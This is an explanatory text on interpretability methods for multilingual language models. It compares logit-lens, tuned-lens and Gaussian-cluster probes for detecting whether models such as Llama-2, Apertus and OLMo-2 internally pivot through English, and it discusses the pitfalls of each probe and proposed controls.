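Ordinary text has no known answer to score, so Bayazit and colleagues used a lens to generate a short continuation from a middle layer and passed it to GlotLID, a language-identification program. They started at the midpoint of each prompt and combined the results over five neighbouring positions. The texts were INCLUDE questions in ten languages and sentences from PUD, a collection of news and Wikipedia text translated into many languages.

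In one version of the probe, the lens always picks the most probable token. In the other, it generates five random continuations, drawing each token from the most probable ones that together hold 90% of the probability. GlotLID scores each continuation for many languages. The researchers kept only the candidate languages' scores, rescaled them to add up to one, and averaged them over the five continuations. Because of this rescaling, even a meaningless continuation is assigned a language, as with normalised word scores.

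With the raw logit lens, English received much more probability than it had in the word tasks. This may be partly because the word tasks count only the correct English word, whereas here any English text counts. If each decoded token also becomes part of the input for the next, as is usual in text generation, one English token makes further English tokens more likely.

They then repeated the procedure with a tuned lens, which corrects the hidden state before decoding it. They trained the corrections on web text in 27 languages, with equal numbers of examples from each. With the tuned lens, most of the probability moved to the language of the prompt.

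### A Gaussian model for each language

The remaining probe doesn't decode any tokens. Shani and Basirat (2025), in *Language Dominance in Multilingual Large Language Models*, proposed it because the unembedding matrix learns to convert only the last layer's states into tokens. Their probe measures which language's hidden states a given state resembles. The procedure for one layer is:

1. Run the model on the same 100 sentences in each of nine languages and save the hidden state for every word.
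2. Find the directions along which these states vary most, and keep just enough of them to cover 98% of the total variance. This step is called principal component analysis, or PCA.
3. For each language, calculate the mean of its states and how they spread around it. These two quantities define a Gaussian distribution, a bell curve in several dimensions.
4. For any state, compare its density under each language's Gaussian.

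If all languages are equally likely beforehand, the probability of language ℓ for a state *h* is

$$P(\ell \mid h) = \frac{\mathcal{N}(h;\, \mu_\ell, \Sigma_\ell)}{\sum_{\ell'} \mathcal{N}(h;\, \mu_{\ell'}, \Sigma_{\ell'})}$$

where μ is the language's mean, Σ describes the spread, and 𝒩 is the density of the Gaussian.

For example, suppose PCA leaves a single direction, along which English states have a mean of 0 and French states a mean of 3, both with a standard deviation of 1. For a state at 2, the English and French densities are in the ratio 0.135 to 0.607, so the probability of French is 82%.

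The probe can assign a state to one language even when another language's mean is closer. If the English states had a standard deviation of 4 and the French ones still had 1, the probe would give a state at 7 a probability of over 99% of being English, although it is closer to the French mean. The probe can therefore assign unusual states from all the other languages to a language whose states are widely spread.

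Shani and Basirat applied the probe to mGPT (1.3 billion parameters) and a version of BLOOM (1.7 billion). If these models translated everything into English, words from other languages should fall into the English cluster in the middle layers. At most 5% of any other language's words did so in either model. Many more fell into the Hindi cluster, including 35% of the Czech words in mGPT. Shani and Basirat found no clear cause, but suggest that punctuation in the Hindi script or the way tokenizers split Hindi may play a role. A wide spread of Hindi states could also produce this pattern.

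Shani and Basirat also averaged the probability that the probe assigns to each language for words from the other languages. In the middle layers it was about 0.1, and they conclude that each language dominates only about 10% of the tokens from other languages. But with nine languages, eight are wrong for any given word, so the wrong languages together receive about 80% of the probability. A probe with no information about language would give every language 11%. The scores are good evidence against a single dominant language, but they don't show that words stay in their own language's region. Shani and Basirat themselves infer a shared space in the middle layers.

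Neither model closely matches Llama-2. English makes up only about 30% of BLOOM's training text, so the lack of English dominance in BLOOM doesn't rule out an English phase in Llama-2, whose training text was 90% English.

Bayazit and colleagues adopted this probe with one simplification. Their Gaussians record the spread along each direction but ignore correlations between directions.

### Dominance, pivot rate and agreement

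Bayazit and colleagues compared the probes using a few measures computed from the language probabilities. Dominance is the probability of the most probable language. The pivot rate is the share of prompts where the most probable language is not the language of the task. Agreement is the share of prompts where two probes rank the same language highest.

The invented example below applies two probes to one layer, using a French and a Turkish question. The third candidate language is Spanish.

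| Question | Probe | Question's language | English | Spanish | Dominance | Pivot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | Logit lens | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.65 | To English |
| French | Gaussian | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.55 | None |
| Turkish | Logit lens | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.70 | None |
| Turkish | Gaussian | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.80 | None |

The pivot rate is 50% for the logit lens and 0% for the Gaussian probe, and the two agree on 50% of the questions. Average dominance is 0.675 for both, because it measures only how concentrated the probabilities are, whichever language leads.

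The number of candidate languages also affects these measures. If a probe spreads its probability evenly across the languages, dominance is 0.11 with nine languages and 0.05 with 21. Bayazit and colleagues found lower dominance and higher pivot rates with the longer list, as one would expect.

### Disagreements across models

The full comparison covers up to 12 models. On INCLUDE questions, which contain no English prompts, the raw logit lens gave English much more probability than the other probes, while the tuned lens and the Gaussian probe favoured the language of the question. The gap between the raw lens and the Gaussian probe was widest for models of intermediate multilingual ability, such as Llama-3.1-8B, especially between 50% and 75% of the way through the model. In those layers, the raw lens still showed a strong English signal, while the Gaussian probe already favoured the question's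 language.

The two probes gave more similar results for Apertus, where both assigned English little probability in late layers. But for some prompts, the Gaussian probe still ranked a language other than English above the question's own. Probes with similar averages can differ on individual prompts. If two probes each rank the question's language first for 60% of prompts, they could agree on whether it ranks first for anywhere from 20% to 100% of prompts, depending on how much the two sets of prompts overlap.

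The Gaussian probe's patterns also differed between models. In Llama-2 and Aya-23, dominance fell sharply near the start and recovered in the middle and late layers. Llama-2's pivots went to English and to other languages, while Aya-23 had a pronounced but temporary rise in pivots to English. In Apertus, dominance stayed low until the late layers, and almost all pivots went to languages other than English. In OLMo-2-7B, a model trained mainly on English, dominance was high in nearly every layer. The subject of the questions made little difference to these patterns.

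Bayazit and colleagues interpret the early fall in dominance as mixing between languages, which the Gaussian probe detects before the decoding probes show any change. They argue that both kinds of probe give real but partial information, because a state can lie among French states and still decode to an English word.

Different measures sometimes agree. *LinguaMap* reports that in Qwen-3-32B, hidden states for different languages became less similar starting at layer 55, the same layer where the target language overtook English in the lens output. The similarity measure supports the claim that the languages separate around this layer, but it can't show that the earlier states are English because it doesn't identify a language.

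### Training checkpoints and instruction tuning

Bayazit and colleagues compared ten checkpoints (copies saved during training) each of OLMo-2-7B and Apertus-8B, using PUD sentences in 21 languages. The checkpoints ranged from about 210 billion to 4 trillion training tokens. They counted a pivot only if the leading language had a probability of at least 0.6, to avoid counting small differences between uncertain scores.

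In OLMo-2, dominance was high from the earliest checkpoint with the Gaussian probe but took the first 20–30% of training to settle with the decoding probe. Confident pivots were rare with the Gaussian probe, but moderately common and slowly increasing with the decoding probe. In Apertus, dominance rose sharply between about 20% and 40% of training with both probes and reached about 0.9 in the late layers.

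Agreement between the probes stayed low throughout training in both models, especially in Apertus. If it was also low in the late layers of Apertus, the two probes must often have assigned the same state to different languages with high confidence. More training therefore made each probe's results clearer but did not bring the probes into agreement.

They also expected instruction tuning, which is further training to follow requests, to strengthen English, because instruction data is often less multilingual than the original training text. Three model families in the comparison (Apertus, Llama-3.1 and EuroLLM) have versions with and without this training. The differences between the two versions were modest and showed no consistent shift toward English.

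Apart from two GPT-2 models and Mistral-Nemo, the models that Bayazit and colleagues tested have 7 to 9 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for larger ones. Unlike the patching studies, theirs didn't intervene on hidden states, so it can't show which measured differences affect the output. We also have no independent record of the language a model uses internally, so the probes' disagreement alone can't show which probe is more accurate. A researcher could create such a record by building a small model that has to pass all text through English words between two sets of layers. Any probe that failed to return English in that model would be unsuitable for detecting a pivot.

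### What the Gaussian probe measures

The Gaussian probe learns from states that the model produces while reading text in each language, so it is likely to return the language of the input. Suppose a model turns every French word into an English one by layer 20, but its states also contain a marker that the text is French. The French cluster at layer 20 then consists entirely of states that hold English words. A state from new French text falls into that cluster, and the probe returns French. It would return English only if the states became hard to distinguish from those for English text.

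A low English score from this probe is therefore weak evidence against an English pivot. Separation between the states for different languages is also weak evidence against a shared concept space, because a language marker could keep states apart even when they contain a concept common to all languages.

The PCA step causes a different error. In *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026) examined a version of Shani and Basirat's method in 21 models from five families. In the larger BLOOM models, Qwen3 and SmolLM3, the layers that appeared to mix languages the most had 98% of their variance in only two directions, out of 1,024 or more in the full states.

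They then trained a simple classifier to identify which of ten languages a state came from. In these layers, its accuracy was at chance when it used only the directions PCA keeps, but 96–99% when it used only those PCA discards. The hidden states still contained information about the language, but the probe had removed it before comparing them. This casts doubt on the middle-layer results for BLOOM, one of Shani and Basirat's two models. It also suggests another explanation for the early fall in dominance that Bayazit and colleagues found in Llama-2 and Aya-23, since they used the same 98% rule. Holmström and colleagues did not test Llama-2 or Aya-23, so it would help to know how many directions PCA kept at each layer of those models.

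The number of directions can affect dominance even when PCA keeps the relevant ones. A Gaussian that ignores correlations multiplies the densities of the separate directions. Suppose a state's density is 1.1 times as high for French as for English in every direction. With two directions, French gets 55% of the probability. With 100, the factors multiply to almost 14,000, and French gets more than 99.9%. OLMo-2's high dominance might therefore partly reflect the number of directions that PCA kept, and not only how well its languages are separated.

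Holmström and colleagues recommend a measure that uses the full hidden state and counts how often a state's nearest neighbours come from other languages. Across the 21 models, this measure had a rank correlation of 0.90 with how well skills learned in English carried over to other languages. It could be used to check claims about language mixing based on the Gaussian probe, but it can't show whether English is the common form, or pivot, for the other languages.

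### The dispute over the tuned lens

Wendler and colleagues rejected the tuned lens in 2024 because its training would "optimize away" the signal they wanted to measure.

The toy model from the explanation of the logit lens shows how easily two lenses can decode the same hidden state into different languages. Its state after layer 5 was (2.8, 0.4), which the logit lens decodes as the English word "flower" with a probability of 0.91. A tuned lens could change this state only by adding the vector (−3.6, 5.2). This gives (−0.8, 5.6), the model's final state, which decodes as the Chinese word 花 with a probability of 0.94.

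A real correction has to work for every text at its layer, including English text. It can if the state contains a marker for the output language, because its matrix can convert that marker into extra probability for words in that language. Swallow shows that even a fixed vector can be enough for one language, since adding the average difference between layers 26 and 40 turned English tokens into Japanese ones.

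In the September 2026 results, English faded and the prompt's language took over, as Wendler and colleagues would have predicted. Bayazit and colleagues suggest that the tuned lens may partly replace intermediate evidence with the language of the final output. But the same shift would occur if the raw lens exaggerated English and the tuned lens corrected the error, and Belrose and colleagues developed the tuned lens to correct that kind of bias. The shift therefore doesn't settle the dispute.

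One way to separate these explanations is to train the correction without any Chinese text and then apply it to Chinese prompts. Such a lens could not have learned to turn an English-leaning state into a Chinese word. If it still returned Chinese in the middle layers, the English in the raw lens's output would probably be an error. English output would be harder to interpret, because a correction trained mostly on English predictions might favour English.

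Reporting how closely the tuned lens matches the final prediction after training would also help. Lopardo and colleagues measured this gap at the input layer in two versions of OLMo-1B. It was about 9.2 bits in the version with one matrix for embedding and unembedding, and 7.0 bits in the version with separate matrices. Where the gap is that large, the lens output is far from what the model will write, so the language of that output deserves little weight. Differences in the gap can also make two models look different even if they treat languages the same way.

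### A shared bias in the logit lens

The raw lens avoids this training problem but relies on middle layers using the same coordinates as the last layer. Lopardo and colleagues note that the coordinates often differ. A mismatch could produce random tokens, but it could also favour one language consistently.

Hidden states in the same layer often share a large component. In the models that Holmström and colleagues studied, the average cosine between two random states ranged from 0.86 to 0.99 in the layers with the most mixing. Through the unembedding matrix, this shared component adds roughly the same amount to a given token's logit for every prompt. If the tokens that gain most are English, English will seem to lead in every prompt. Later layers may remove this component before the model produces any output.

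A researcher could test this by averaging the states at each layer over equal amounts of text in many languages, subtracting that average from the state of interest and applying the lens again. If English then lost its lead, the lead would have come from the component shared across languages. This wouldn't prove the lens wrong, because a model that prepares English output by default would also have a shared English component.

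### Scoring English words for the wrong concept

A simpler control uses the original word lists. When the answer is 花 ("flower"), the researcher also scores a pair of words for an unrelated concept, such as "fish" and 鱼. If the state is biased towards English in general, "fish" should also score higher than 鱼, but it should not if "flower" scores higher than 花 only because the concept of a flower lies close to the English word.

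The closest published check comes from *Getting More from Less* (2024), which used the logit lens on Mistral-7B before and after further training. Besides the correct answer, it scored the other possible answers to the task, and found that their English forms had a probability of nearly zero. This shows that the lens picked out a particular English word. It doesn't rule out a general preference for English, because the softmax can hide such a preference, as these invented logits show:

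| Word | Logit with a general English preference | Probability | Logit without one | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| flower | 9 | 95.0% | 9 | 95.2% |
| 花 | 6 | 4.7% | 6 | 4.7% |
| fish | 3 | 0.24% | 0 | 0.01% |
| 鱼 | 0 | 0.01% | 0 | 0.01% |

"Fish" has a probability close to zero in both cases, and the scores for "flower" and 花 are almost identical. The difference appears only in the logits. With a general preference, English leads by 3 points for both concepts, so the preference explains the whole lead of "flower" over 花. Without it, English leads by 3 points for the flower and by nothing for the fish. The control should therefore compare the two leads:

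$$\Delta = (z_{\text{flower}} - z_{花}) - (z_{\text{fish}} - z_{鱼})$$

Here *z* is a token's logit, and Δ is the part of the English lead that is specific to the right concept. Δ is 0 in the first case and 3 in the second. The Chinese–English pairs from 2024 suit this test well because each word is a single token. Averaging over the more than 100 wrong concepts available for each prompt would reduce the effect of words that are common in one language and rare in the other. No study appears to report this comparison for the 2024 prompts.

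Two findings suggest that at least some models have a general preference for English. In Wendler and colleagues' map of Llama-2's hidden states, states near one English answer were also close to the other English answers. Qian and Scherrer found a rise in English function words, which aren't tied to any one concept, when Gemma-3-4B translated into Norwegian Nynorsk. This second finding is weaker evidence than it seems, because "the" is often the correct first word of an English translation.

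The preference might also be for the Latin alphabet. In the same Gemma runs, tokens in Latin letters rose from about 50% of the probability at layer 15 to 94% at layer 19, three layers before the English function words peaked. Adding a word such as *ikan*, Indonesian for "fish", to the control would help distinguish the two. If *ikan* gained as much over 鱼 as "fish" did, the preference would be for Latin letters rather than for English specifically.
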